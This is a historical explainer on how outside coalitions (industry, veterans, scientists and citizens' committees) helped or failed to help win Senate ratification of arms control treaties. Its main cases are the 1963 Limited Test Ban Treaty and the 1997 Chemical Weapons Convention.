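# Industry, veterans and civic coalitions in arms control ratification campaigns

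## Why does a president need outside support to get a treaty through the Senate?

Under the United States Constitution, a president can negotiate a treaty but needs the "advice and consent" of the Senate, by a vote of two thirds of the senators present, before joining it. The Senate votes on a resolution of ratification, which grants its consent and sets out any conditions. The president can then ratify the treaty, meaning formally commit the country to it. A ratification campaign is the organised effort, inside and outside government, to find the votes. In several arms control fights since 1963, people outside government have joined that effort, including chemical executives, retired generals, former cabinet members and scientists.

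A treaty needs two votes in favour for every vote against, so if all 100 senators vote, 67 must agree and 34 can block it. The Senate needs fewer votes when senators are absent, because Rule XXX in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 112th Congress* counts only those present. Three senators missed the 2010 vote on New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia, so 65 of the remaining 97 votes would have been enough. The Senate approved it 71 to 26, according to Senate Democrats' *Senate Roll Call Vote #00298*.

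The two-thirds requirement applies to the final vote on a treaty. A simple majority decides nearly everything before that, including amendments to the treaty and conditions in the resolution, which gives opponents another way to block it. If 51 senators attach a condition that the president or the other countries cannot accept, the treaty fails no matter how many senators say they support it. In 1997 the Senate had to reject five such "killer" conditions before it could consent to the Chemical Weapons Convention, a worldwide ban on poison gas weapons. One would have kept the United States from joining until Russia did. Two of the five lost by only 56 to 44.

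| Treaty | What it does | Senate vote | Two thirds of votes cast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water | 24 September 1963: 80–19 | 66 | Approved |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and sends inspectors to check | 24 April 1997: 74–26 | 67 | Approved |
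| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Bans all nuclear test explosions, including those underground | 13 October 1999: 48–51 | 66 | Rejected |
| New START | Limits the United States and Russia to 1,550 strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each | 22 December 2010: 71–26 | 65 | Approved |

The 1997 and 2010 votes were closer than they look. The Chemical Weapons Convention would have failed if eight supporters had switched sides, and New START would have failed if seven had. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty did not win even a simple majority in 1999.

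### Who decides whether there is a vote

Even with 67 supporters, a president cannot get a treaty approved unless the Senate votes on it, and several people can prevent that vote. A treaty goes first to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which has no deadline to act. The committee can send the treaty to the full Senate, with or without a favourable recommendation, or do nothing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), a treaty does not die at the end of a two-year Congress as a bill does. But if the full Senate has not finished with it by then, it goes back to the committee, which has to report it again.

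Once a treaty is out of committee, the majority leader (the head of the larger party in the Senate) normally decides when to bring it to the floor. The leader can do this by motion, but debate on the treaty then has no fixed end unless 60 senators vote to close it. A more orderly route is unanimous consent, in which all senators agree beforehand on a date, the hours of debate and a list of amendments, but a single objection blocks it. *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Krepon, Smithson and Parachini, 1997) reports that hard-line opponents objected so freely in 1997 that the number of senators needed to get a debate had in effect risen from 60 to 100.

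These rules let one person, Jesse Helms, the North Carolina Republican who chaired the committee in those years, delay the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States had signed in January 1993. Helms held the treaty until December 1995, when Senator John Kerry, a Democrat, won a promise of its release during bargaining over a State Department bill. The committee approved it in 1996 over Helms's opposition, and the leaders scheduled a vote for that September. The Clinton administration then withdrew it because, Helms told the Senate the following spring, it did not have 67 votes (Congressional Record, 1997). A new Congress began in January 1997, so the treaty went back to Helms. In March he presented a list of demands and promised that unless they were met, the treaty "will not leave my committee".

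Trent Lott, the majority leader, could bypass Helms but wanted a concession in return. On 17 April President Clinton approved a plan to merge three foreign affairs agencies into the State Department, which Helms had sought for years. The same day, Lott and the Democratic leader announced unanimous consent to hold a vote by 24 April. This was a side deal, a concession on another matter in exchange for progress on a treaty, although Clinton denied any link. His national security adviser told reporters that in their place he wouldn't have believed the denial either. Outside supporters were involved even at this stage. Former presidents Ford and Bush had telephoned Lott at seven that morning to ask for his vote.

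New START also nearly failed for lack of time. Jon Kyl, the Arizona Republican whose support the White House was seeking, said on 16 November 2010 that he did not think the Senate could complete the treaty in the weeks left after that month's elections. Arms Control Today reported that President Obama then had to choose between an uncertain public campaign without Kyl and a delay until the next Congress. Under the rules, a delay would have meant that the treaty had to start again in committee. Obama chose the campaign, and Republicans dropped their threat to block a vote only in its last days.

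### Why a few senators of the other party matter most

Presidents can usually count on their own party's senators. All 45 Democrats voted for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 51*, but President Clinton also needed 22 of the 55 Republicans. Shortly before the vote, the White House counted eight Republicans as solid, eleven as leaning towards the treaty, twelve as undecided and ten as leaning against. It therefore needed 14 more votes from the 33 senators who were leaning or undecided. In the end, 29 Republicans voted yes.

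The arithmetic was similar in 2010. Walker, in *Senate Consideration of New START*, assumed that all 57 Democrats would vote for the treaty and calculated that it would need ten more votes. No Democrat opposed it, as Roll Call's *Senate Ratifies START, Eyes Finish* (2010) noted, and 13 Republicans voted for it.

The pattern has exceptions. In 1963 one of the most formidable doubters about President Kennedy's test ban was a Democrat, Richard Russell of Georgia, who chaired the Armed Services Committee. Many treaties also need little or no campaign. The Senate approved the first START treaty by 93 to 6 in 1992, its successor START II by 87 to 4 in 1996, and the Moscow Treaty on nuclear reductions by 95 to 0 in 2003. Republican administrations had negotiated all three, which may have helped win Republican votes. But they had also negotiated most of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which still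 faced four years of trouble.

When a treaty is in trouble, the administration is poorly placed to argue for it. It is defending its own work and stands to gain a political victory, and the senators whose votes it most needs see it as the other party. Krepon and colleagues described the Republican Senate of 1997 as deeply suspicious of diplomacy and of the State Department in particular. Senators who won't listen to a cabinet secretary may listen to an endorser, meaning a person or group outside the administration that publicly takes a side on a treaty.

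It is harder to tell how much difference that hearing makes. Krepon, Smithson and Parachini all worked at the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute that had spent months helping the campaign for the convention, so they had good reason to rate outside help highly. Smithson's essay nevertheless gives the most credit for the result to two Republican senators, Richard Lugar and John McCain, and that judgment carries some weight because it goes against the bias one would expect.

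### What outsiders can supply

Most obviously, a president needs outside groups to provide believable information about what a treaty will cost, and the best source is whoever will have to pay. In the week before the 1997 vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention, Helms gave his Republican colleagues a large stack of forms that he said chemical plants would have to fill in. Industry representatives visited the same offices with the real forms, which were short and which the industry had helped the government design and test.

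A senator who is already persuaded of a treaty's merits may still fear how his voters will react. He needs political cover, which is support from a source those voters trust that helps him defend a vote some of them dislike. Nearly every living Republican who had served as secretary of state or defence backed New START, according to Brookings' *Senate Ratifies New START*, so the 13 Republicans who defied their leaders to vote for it could cite respected members of their own party. Opponents can arrange cover too. A week before the vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention, Republican leaders brought up a domestic ban on chemical and biological weapons, which the Senate passed by 53 to 44, so that senators could vote against the treaty and still say they had acted against chemical weapons.

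Outsiders can also draw public attention to a treaty. Most voters never think about arms control treaties, and a senator can easily let one die if nobody is paying attention. In 1997 a small organisation called the National Security News Service sent more than 800 information packets to editorial writers and made hundreds of follow-up calls. By its campaign's count, 102 newspapers ran 171 editorials for the convention, while nine ran 17 against it. Such attention can be superficial. Supporters emphasised a poll in which 84 per cent of Americans favoured the treaty, but Helms replied on the Senate floor that the question had described a worldwide ban, which in his view the convention was not. He said that if he had been polled knowing as little as most people did, he would probably have been among the 84 per cent himself. His objection to the wording was reasonable, but it does little to show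 that better-informed voters would have sided with him.

Pressure from a senator's own state is more direct because it comes from people who can vote him out. Campaigners sorted newspaper editorials on the treaty by state and sent them to the senators concerned. Connie Mack of Florida voted against the treaty even though campaigners had sent him 13 editorials from eight Florida papers and told him in a note that no paper in the state had opposed it.

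### Who the outsiders are

A trade association, which represents the companies of one industry, can tell senators what the whole industry will accept, but it has to persuade its members first. A single company speaks only for itself, though it may employ people in an undecided senator's state or have customers it can mobilise. Working Assets, a politically active long-distance telephone company, alerted hundreds of thousands of subscribers to the chemical weapons vote and reported that more than 30,000 of them sent a message to the Senate.

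Veterans' groups and retired officers play different roles in a ratification campaign, though people tend to group them together. A veterans' group has members in every state and speaks for those who did the fighting. A retired general or admiral speaks as an individual and offers a professional judgement on whether the armed forces can do without a weapon. Unlike either of them, the serving chiefs of the armed forces testify as part of the administration that wants the treaty. A retired officer is free to oppose the treaty.

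Former officials sometimes campaign against a treaty. In September 1996 Caspar Weinberger, who had been President Reagan's defence secretary, brought senators a list of more than fifty former members of the Reagan and Bush administrations who opposed the Chemical Weapons Convention. The White House sent the director of its arms control agency, whom Weinberger outranked, to answer him. Within days the administration withdrew the treaty, though the approaching presidential election was also a major reason.

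Scientists are most useful on technical questions, such as whether inspectors could detect cheating. They also lent their prestige in 1997, when Nobel laureates and members of the National Academy of Sciences signed a call for prompt ratification. Religious bodies make the moral case to their congregations, and several national Jewish organisations issued statements supporting the convention. Arms control groups do much of the daily work, writing briefings and collecting signatures from other supporters. But Parachini concedes in an essay that most of these groups did not know enough Republican senators.

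Many of these groups are charities. Their donors can deduct gifts from taxable income, and in return tax law bars the groups from making lobbying a substantial part of their activities. The statute does not define "substantial", so a charity that wants certainty can instead choose a fixed spending limit, set on a sliding scale of up to $1 million a year. A charity can generally explain what a treaty says, but asking a senator to vote for it counts as lobbying. Trade associations are not charities and face no such ceiling.

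Limits on lobbying split the supporters of the Chemical Weapons Convention into three overlapping coalitions in 1997. More than twenty organisations met at the Stimson Center as the Poison Gas Task Force, which kept to public education. It commissioned a poll, gathered facts and faxed them to about 700 offices. Groups that had registered to lobby met weekly as the Monday Lobby, which Stimson did not attend. The Chemical Manufacturers Association ran separate meetings for its member companies' lobbyists and their allies. No one formally coordinated the three coalitions. Stimson had been publishing on the convention since 1993 and knew it better than almost anyone in Washington, but it could not spend much time asking for votes. Its president later admitted that the need for such caution had caused some hard feelings.

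## How did a citizens' committee help win the 1963 test ban?

The Limited Test Ban Treaty was the world's first formal agreement to control nuclear arms. Negotiators settled its text in Moscow on 25 July 1963, and within two weeks President Kennedy was meeting members of the Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban to plan how to get it through the Senate. The committee included peace activists, clergy, trade unionists, businessmen and scientists, and its main organiser was the magazine editor Norman Cousins. The polls and vote counts of that summer are consistent with the committee having made a modest contribution, but they don't fit well with popular retellings in which it saved the treaty by turning a hostile public around in a few weeks.

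### Norman Cousins before the campaign

Cousins edited the *Saturday Review*, a large arts and public affairs magazine. In 1957 he helped found the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE, which became the best-known American group opposed to nuclear testing. He had unusual access to presidents of both parties. Cousins told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, that President Eisenhower had asked him in 1959 to go to the Soviet Union as a private citizen and look for openings that diplomats were too cautious to explore.

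Wittner's *Looking Back* gives the fullest short account of how Norman Cousins acted as a go-between for Kennedy. In late 1962 Pope John XXIII asked Cousins to speak to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about relations with the Vatican. Before he left, Kennedy asked him to persuade Khrushchev that the United States really did want a test ban. Cousins and Khrushchev talked for more than three hours that December, and five days later Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long letter of proposals. Talks then stuck on the number of inspections a year. Khrushchev had persuaded his colleagues to accept two or three, which he believed would satisfy Washington, and he felt betrayed when Kennedy asked for more. Cousins went back in April 1963 and, after six hours, got Khrushchev to accept that there had been an honest misunderstanding.

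Cousins next urged Kennedy to make a speech calling for an end to the Cold War. Wittner treats this as the origin of Kennedy's address at American University on 10 June, which led to the final round of negotiations. The Council on Foreign Relations gives Cousins a smaller role, saying that Kennedy had been considering such a speech for a while and that a letter from Cousins helped persuade him to go ahead.

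In its 1961 pamphlet *A Nuclear test ban treaty now*, which lists Cousins as co-chairman, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) told sympathetic organisations to start planning the public support that a treaty would need in the Senate. SANE also rejected a "half-treaty" that would ban tests in the atmosphere and large tests underground but leave small underground tests legal. The 1963 treaty left all underground tests legal to get around the dispute over inspections, but Cousins campaigned for it anyway.

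### The meeting of 7 August

The American, British and Soviet foreign ministers signed the treaty in Moscow on 5 August, according to the JFK Library. Kennedy met members of the Citizens Committee at the White House two days later and sent the treaty to the Senate the day after that. In his *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), he called it the first concrete result of eighteen years of effort to limit the arms race.

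Kennedy recorded the meeting. According to the tape description in Miller Center's *Meetings*, he thanked the committee for helping to sway public opinion, and its members discussed their work so far and a coming advertising campaign. A jackhammer outside drowned out much of the conversation until Kennedy asked for the drilling to stop. So the committee was already at work before the Senate had the treaty, and the president was reviewing its plans himself.

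Common Dreams (2013), drawing on a book by the writer James Douglass, reports that Kennedy warned the organisers that the job would be very tough and promised them his total support. According to the article, the members included religious leaders, union representatives, scientists, Nobel laureates, "some business executives" and representatives of many of the strongest peace organisations. The publisher's note to *The improbable triumvirate*, Cousins's memoir of these events, says that Cousins co-chaired the committee and that Kennedy had asked for it to be formed.

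Cousins did most of his work in private. Wittner describes him meeting congressional leaders, White House officials and Kennedy to plan and direct the public campaign. He also worked with friendly senators. David Cohen, then a young lobbyist, recalls in the Council for a Livable World's *Building on Our Gains for CTBT and Remembering* (2009) working for the treaty alongside Cousins and Hubert Humphrey, the Minnesota Democrat who had long championed a test ban in the Senate.

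The committee was less independent than its name suggests, since it existed because Kennedy wanted it and it planned with his staff. But its members had reputations of their own, and a bishop or company president who signed an advertisement gave the treaty credibility that Kennedy could not supply himself.

### Letters, sermons and radio time

Other groups campaigned alongside the committee. One was the Federation of American Scientists, a national body of scientists and engineers, some of whom had helped to build nuclear weapons. Soon after 31 July, it sent out an extra issue of its newsletter, *Nuclear Test Ban Special* (1963), asking members to do five things promptly.

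The newsletter first asked members to travel to Washington and urge a senator either to commit himself or to explain why he would not. Members who could not travel were to write, and to get others to write, "especially business men on their business letterheads". The newsletter stressed finding people who had never written to a senator before. Members should also encourage local radio programmes, newspaper editorials and meetings with business groups, all ending in some action that a senator would notice. They should ask local ministers to make the treaty a subject for Sunday discussion and urge their congregations to write. Long-distance telephone calls would also help if a letter or visit followed. Members were to report what they had done so that the Washington office could follow up.

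The Federation also used its newsletter to seek free airtime. On 26 July the Federal Communications Commission had reaffirmed that a radio station that broadcast one side of a public controversy had to offer similar opportunities to the other. The Federation printed the ruling so that members could show it to station managers who had carried opponents of the treaty.

Business letterheads probably mattered so much because of which senators were undecided. The Federation printed a list of 24 senators who needed "encouragement", and most of them were Republicans. The list included both senators from Iowa, Vermont and North Carolina, as well as Everett Dirksen of Illinois, the Senate Republican leader. Most of the Democrats on it came from the South or the West.

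Peace groups were badly placed to influence these senators. SANE's 1961 pamphlet named among its supporters Norman Thomas, the country's best-known socialist, and Martin Luther King Jr. In the summer of 1963, King's name did not help with the white voters who had elected segregationists such as Sam Ervin of North Carolina, who was on the Federation's list. A Republican from Iowa was unlikely to worry about losing socialist votes. But such senators already listened to local bankers and manufacturers, and nobody would mistake them for habitual protesters, so a letter from one gave a senator political cover. This would explain why Kennedy wanted business figures on a committee that already had plenty of peace activists, who were bound to support the treaty anyway.

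### What the public thought

The claim that the committee reversed public opinion rests on two figures from Ken Butigan, who directs an organisation that promotes nonviolence. In an article that Common Dreams and Waging Nonviolence (2013) both published, he wrote that polling in August showed 80 per cent of the public against the treaty, and that a little over a month later 80 per cent were for it. He does not name a poll for either figure, and the surviving surveys from that summer rule out the first.

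| Survey | What it asked about | For | Against | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris, published 8 July | A test-ban agreement with the Russians, before there was a treaty | 73% | 17% | 10% |
| Gallup, August | Whether the Senate should approve the treaty | 61% | 18% | 21% |
| Survey Research Center, men | The treaty | – | 13.6% | 21.5%, including those who had not heard of it |
| Survey Research Center, women | The treaty | – | 12.5% | 47.3%, including those who had not heard of it |

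The first row comes from *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* (Harris, 1963). The Democratic National Committee liked this result enough to reprint it. The Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, an alliance of arms control groups, later republished the Gallup figures. *Public Opinion and the Test Ban Treaty* (Terchek, 1970) cites the academic survey in the last two rows.

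Gallup's poll is the most useful of the three because Gallup asked about the decision the Senate had to make, in the month when the public was supposedly four to one against. Eighteen per cent were opposed. Among people with an opinion, supporters outnumbered opponents by more than three to one (77 per cent to 23). If support really did reach 80 per cent in September, it had not risen much.

The 80 per cent figure may have come from a count of letters to Congress and the White House. Such a count differs from a poll because only people who care enough write, and opponents of a treaty with the Soviet Union cared a great deal. A senator could receive many angry letters from a state where most people favoured the treaty but did not write. This explanation is only a guess, but it would fit the Federation's efforts to find people who had never written before.

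Kennedy still had reason to worry about public opinion. Harris found that only 47 per cent of Americans supported an agreement without qualification. Another 26 per cent attached conditions, and 11 per cent of the public would accept a ban only with inspection, which the treaty did not provide for. Nearly all the outright opponents gave the same reason, that Russia would break its word. In the same survey, 82 per cent approved of Kennedy's decision to resume American tests after the Soviets had resumed theirs. Opponents would have had a narrow majority if they had persuaded everyone who was unsure or had conditions that the Soviets would cheat. The high number of people in the academic survey who had no view, or had never heard of the treaty, suggests that the committee's main problem was indifference. It needed to get people who mildly approved of the treaty to say so to a senator.

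### The opponents

The best-known opponent was Edward Teller, a physicist who had played a leading part in developing the hydrogen bomb. The Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963) names him as one of the three main witnesses against the treaty, along with John Foster, director of the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, and Admiral Lewis Strauss, a former chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. Teller told senators on 20 August that the treaty was "a step away from safety, possibly a step toward war", as the Ithaca Journal (1963) reported that evening.

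*Quick Approval Seen For Test Ban Treaty* (Democrat and Chronicle, 1963) summarised his case. He thought that the Soviets might have gained a decisive lead in understanding the effects of nuclear explosions from their tests since 1961, and that the treaty would stop the United States from catching up. He argued that it would let the Soviets keep their advantage in very large bombs, prevent the United States from checking whether its missile silos could survive an attack, and hold back the development of a defence against missiles. He also argued that nobody could police the treaty completely.

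Missile defence took up the most time at the hearings. Teller imagined the Soviets building a defence and then breaking the treaty. He said they could set off 100 or 500 explosions in the following week to check that it worked, and if it did, "they will have won the world". He thought the United States would be lucky to begin meaningful tests within three months.

The administration's scientists answered him point by point. Harold Brown, the Pentagon's director of research, said that missile defence was difficult mostly because it required detecting incoming missiles early, telling real warheads from decoys and tracking many objects at once. He said that further nuclear tests would do little to solve those problems, and that designers could develop the warheads through underground tests. Herbert York, Brown's predecessor, argued that missiles would always have a large advantage over defences,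 so the country should concentrate on making sure its own could get through. George Kistiakowsky, who had been Eisenhower's science adviser, pointed out that a typical weapon system took three to eight years to develop, so a delay of a few months mattered much less. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara conceded that the Soviets were ahead on very large bombs, but said that the United States had repeatedly chosen not to build them because smaller weapons destroyed more targets for the same resources.

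The Federation's newsletter reported that many senators were perplexed to hear eminent scientists contradict one another. The Federation was not neutral, since it had endorsed the treaty and sent two witnesses to the hearings, but senators who could not judge the physics did have to decide which physicist to believe. Several technical witnesses tried to help them by noting that Teller's expertise was in bombs and did not extend to complete defence systems. Cousins, who was not a scientist, debated Teller several times on television.

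Military opposition came mostly from serving officers and their allies in the Senate. The JFK Library's *Newly Declassified 1963 Presidential Recording Presents Executive Exchange on Nuclear Test Ban* (2007) announced the release of a tape on which Kennedy discusses the opposition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But the Office of the Historian's *August 1963* records that on 12 August the chiefs issued a joint statement that noted their concerns and supported the treaty, in return for promises that included continued underground testing. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, endorsed the treaty behind closed doors more reluctantly than the others.

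That left a subcommittee under John Stennis, a Mississippi Democrat, which had studied the military side of testing for eleven months. As the Senate debate opened in September, it distributed a 25-page report, backed by six of its seven members, that warned of serious and perhaps formidable disadvantages to the United States, according to Time's *The Congress*. The Federation noted with some pleasure that the report quoted only three Air Force generals and the Soviet defence minister.

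Retired officers disagreed about the treaty, and Strauss opposed it. William Harrison, a retired lieutenant general who had been the senior United Nations delegate at the Korean armistice talks, gave it guarded support in Christianity Today's *Test Ban*. He saw only a very small chance that the Communists would honour it, but thought Christians should take that chance in the hope of reducing fallout and the risk of nuclear war. His argument was probably more persuasive to religious readers who distrusted Moscow than anything SANE could have written.

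### Did the committee change the result?

The treaty won 80 votes on 24 September, 14 more than it needed. The one absentee, Clair Engle of California, was recovering from a brain operation and sent word that he would have voted yes, according to Realtime1960s' *U.S. Senate Votes to Ratify Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Fifteen supporters would have had to switch sides to defeat the treaty, which is a lot of votes to credit to one committee.

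The timing makes the claim even harder to believe. On 24 July, before negotiators had finished the text, the New York Daily News (1963) reported that Kennedy was convinced he could win in the Senate "in a big way". Five days later, officials were predicting at least 80 votes in favour, possibly 83, and a hard core of about 20 senators against, according to a Reuters report published in New Zealand as The Press' *Test Ban Treaty* (1963). The final vote almost exactly matched this forecast, which came nine days before the Citizens Committee met Kennedy.

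Some senators had also made up their minds by then. On 2 August, Ralph Yarborough, a Texas Democrat, announced in a radio address on more than a hundred stations that he would vote for the treaty. The Texas Observer's *The Test Ban Treaty* (1963) printed the address in full. By 18 August, William Fulbright, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, expected fewer than 20 votes against.

Kennedy sounded more confident about the treaty in public than in private. At a news conference on 1 August, he expressed confidence that the Senate would approve it, as Realtime1960s records. He told aides that getting it through would be "almost in the nature of a miracle", a remark that a University of Cambridge thesis, *John F. Kennedy and the Summer of Peace, 1963*, cites as evidence of his pessimism. Both statements may have been tactical, since he had good reason to sound sure of victory to wavering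 senators and to tell his staff and volunteers that everything depended on them. He may also have been truly worried, because a forecast in July could not allow for what Teller and the generals would say in August.

The Federation counted 22 senators as probable opponents, close to the officials' figure of about 20, another 24 as doubtful and the remaining 54 as safe. Kennedy therefore needed at least 13 of the doubtful senators if everyone else voted as expected. The Federation admitted that it had been cautious and had listed everyone about whom it had the slightest doubt. Even so, opponents could have blocked the treaty by winning half of the 24, but they fell far short. Only 19 senators voted against the treaty, so at least three of the 22 probable opponents must have voted for it. One of those 22, Henry Jackson of Washington, a Democrat whom senators respected on military matters, gave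 the treaty significant if unenthusiastic support.

These senators' reasons are much harder to establish. The Federation told its members that the doubtful senators were waiting to hear from their constituents. If that was true, the letter-writing mattered, but the Federation had a motive to say so because it was trying to get people to write letters. Other events in the same weeks may also have influenced the senators. The military chiefs endorsed the treaty. Richard Russell, the Armed Services chairman, kept an open mind until well into August and then came out against it, apparently too late to take many votes with him. The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by 16 to 1, although Time noted that several of those 16 reserved the right to change their minds.

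Republicans also had reasons to vote for the treaty that had nothing to do with Cousins. Eisenhower had proposed a partial test ban to Khrushchev in 1959. The Daily News reported that he had privately offered to help Kennedy win the vote and was prepared to testify if necessary. Administration strategists thought they could also call on Allen Dulles, who had run the CIA under Eisenhower, and Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican candidate for vice president in 1960. A Republican senator could defend a yes vote by saying he was supporting Eisenhower's idea.

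Dirksen probably mattered more than any of them. The Federation listed him as doubtful in early August, but by September he was working with the Democratic leader, Mike Mansfield, to reassure other senators. Kennedy acknowledged in his *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (1963) that the two men had suggested he restate his promises about military preparedness in writing. Dirksen told reporters that the letter would be "extremely helpful" in calming some senators' fears, according to The Press' *Test-Ban Treaty* (1963). He declared his own support on the day the Stennis report came out, and the Federation thought this did much to weaken the report's effect.

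A 2013 newspaper column in Itemlive gives a less flattering explanation for Dirksen's change of heart, claiming that Kennedy won him over by agreeing to drop an investigation of Sherman Adams, who had been Eisenhower's chief of staff. Nobody has proved the alleged deal, and Dirksen's public conduct makes sense without it, since he asked for military assurances and got them. Both explanations attribute his vote to his dealings with the White House and give the Citizens Committee little part in it.

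Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, credits the result to the committee's efforts, the administration's lobbying, and the breadth and depth of anti-nuclear feeling in the country. He admires Cousins, but his list is reasonable if it isn't read as a ranking. The committee's most plausible contribution was to keep some doubtful senators from turning against the treaty, through advertisements and letters, while Teller on television and the Stennis subcommittee warned of danger. No one can say how many senators it may have kept, and changing the outcome would have taken at least fifteen lost votes.

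Anti-nuclear groups may have had more influence before the treaty existed. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Power of Women Strike for Peace*, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later credited SANE, the chemist Linus Pauling and the protest movement Women Strike for Peace, and not the arms controllers inside the government, with persuading the president to support it. Kennedy had favoured a test ban since 1956, so he cannot have needed much persuading in principle, but years of public alarm about radioactive fallout gave him a reason to use his political influence to pursue one. Cousins's trips to Moscow also date from this earlier period, and they are better evidence of his importance than the Senate vote.

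The campaign also aimed to win by a wide margin. Officials told Reuters in July that they hoped for near unanimity and would treat 80 votes as a mark of confidence in Kennedy's search for further agreements with the Soviet Union. The Federation asked its members to work for a substantial majority for the same reason. The Cambridge thesis argues that the campaign achieved this aim and made peaceful coexistence with the Soviet Union a popular position. In his *Statement by the President Following the Senate Vote* (1963), Kennedy took the support from both parties as evidence of wide public backing. But the Federation's newsletter that September described many senators, including powerful committee members, as going along reluctantly, and cited widespread reports that their reluctance was already holding back Kennedy's plans for more arms control.

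## Why did the chemical industry support a treaty that would regulate it?

The 1963 test ban required almost nothing of private business, and the arms control treaties that followed required little more. A 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let Soviet inspectors into two plants run by American contractors, but that was unusual. The Chemical Weapons Convention required much more of business because many of the chemicals used to make poison gas are also used to make pesticides, medicines and plastics. Thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, is one reaction away from mustard gas. Inspectors therefore have to visit ordinary commercial plants to check whether a country is making chemical weapons.

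The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), the American industry's main trade association, supported the treaty anyway and helped negotiate it. Its members had sound commercial reasons that many smaller companies did not share.

### What the convention requires of companies

The convention sorts chemicals by how easily they can become weapons and how much ordinary trade there is in them. The riskiest are on three lists, called schedules, and a fourth group covers most other organic (carbon-based) chemicals that companies make in bulk. The rules in the table come from *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress. Senator Joseph Biden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, gave the numbers of American sites at a hearing on 15 April 1997 (transcript in the committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention*,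 1997).

| Group | Example | Yearly amount that triggers a declaration | Notice of a routine inspection | Exports to countries outside the treaty | American sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | 100 grams | 24 hours | Forbidden | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne | 48 hours | Forbidden after three years | Fewer than 35 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 120 hours | Allowed with a certificate of peaceful use | About 100 |
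| Other organic chemicals | Most carbon compounds | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 120 hours | Unrestricted | Up to 1,800 |

Producers in all four groups have to file declarations, as do companies that only process or use Schedule 2 chemicals. The administration expected about 2,000 American sites to file, and about 1,800 of them had little to report. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge, showed senators the three-page form for these sites. Companies gave their name and address and the plant's location, and ticked a box for the range of its output. They did not have to say which chemicals the plant made. The other 140 or so sites had to give quantities for the past year and forecasts for the next, and to report any significant change of plan five days ahead.

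In a routine inspection, a team of about six to ten people looks over the equipment, audits records and takes samples. Schedule 2 plants could expect an initial visit and then up to two a year, each lasting no more than 96 hours. Schedule 3 plants and makers of other organic chemicals were much less likely to be inspected, because the treaty capped their inspections at 20 a year for the whole country. Reinsch expected about 40 American commercial sites a year to receive a routine inspection of any kind.

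Challenge inspections are more open-ended. A member country that suspects a hidden weapons programme can request one at any site in another member country, even a site that has nothing to do with chemicals. At an undeclared site, the inspectors arrive within 48 hours of the government receiving notice. The two sides can then spend up to 72 hours negotiating over what the team may see, and the inspection can last 84 hours. An executive council of 41 countries has 12 hours to block a request that it considers frivolous or abusive. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that the industry expected few requests for challenge inspections, since making one amounts to accusing another government of cheating.

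The administration's total of 2,000 was far below earlier estimates. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment had given preliminary figures of 200 to 300 plants for Schedule 2, roughly 1,000 for Schedule 3 and at least 10,000 for other organic chemicals. Exemptions probably explain much of the drop. By 1997 the administration said plastics makers, oil refiners and brewers would have nothing to declare, although member countries still had to approve some of these exemptions that May. Opponents still cited figures of up to 8,000 companies. Biden complained of "old numbers and scare tactics", although 8,000 was lower than the 1993 estimate.

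### How the industry changed its mind

Chemical companies had once fought restrictions on chemical weapons. Some of them made poison gas during the First World War, and they lobbied successfully against Senate approval of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of such weapons. The United States did not join until 1975. By then, companies had learned from the Vietnam War that military work could damage their public image. Students held hundreds of demonstrations against campus recruiters from Dow, which made napalm. Seven makers of the herbicide Agent Orange later settled a lawsuit by veterans who blamed it for their illnesses, and Monsanto's share was about $83 million.

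The CMA began supporting a worldwide ban in 1978. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, one reason was that American companies no longer made chemical weapons, so a ban would not reduce their sales. The association also expected to get a better treaty by joining the negotiations than by waiting for the result. It also recognized that supporting a ban on poison gas would help the industry's reputation, while opposing one would badly damage it.

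Winzoski (2011), in *Opting Out of the Iron Triangle*, argues that this concern for reputation was the main cause. In her account, an industry will accept a costly regulation if doing so repairs its image and protects its profits in the long run. The worst damage of the period came in December 1984, when gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The association had first supported a ban six years earlier, so Bhopal may help explain why that support hardened but not why it began. In October 1987 the association's board formally committed the industry to working for the treaty, and a group of executives from ten major companies met regularly with government officials. In 1990 Occidental Chemical refused to sell the Army an ingredient for a new nerve gas weapon. A notorious toxic waste site at Love Canal, in New York State, had already damaged its parent company's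 reputation.

Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s gave the slow negotiations new political impetus. It also reminded people that a weapons programme can start from the kind of chemicals legitimate companies sell. Frederick Webber, the CMA's president, told senators in 1997 that the industry had a special responsibility to prevent chemicals from being diverted to weapons. But the association had supported a ban since before the war began, so the war, like Bhopal, can at most have strengthened that support.

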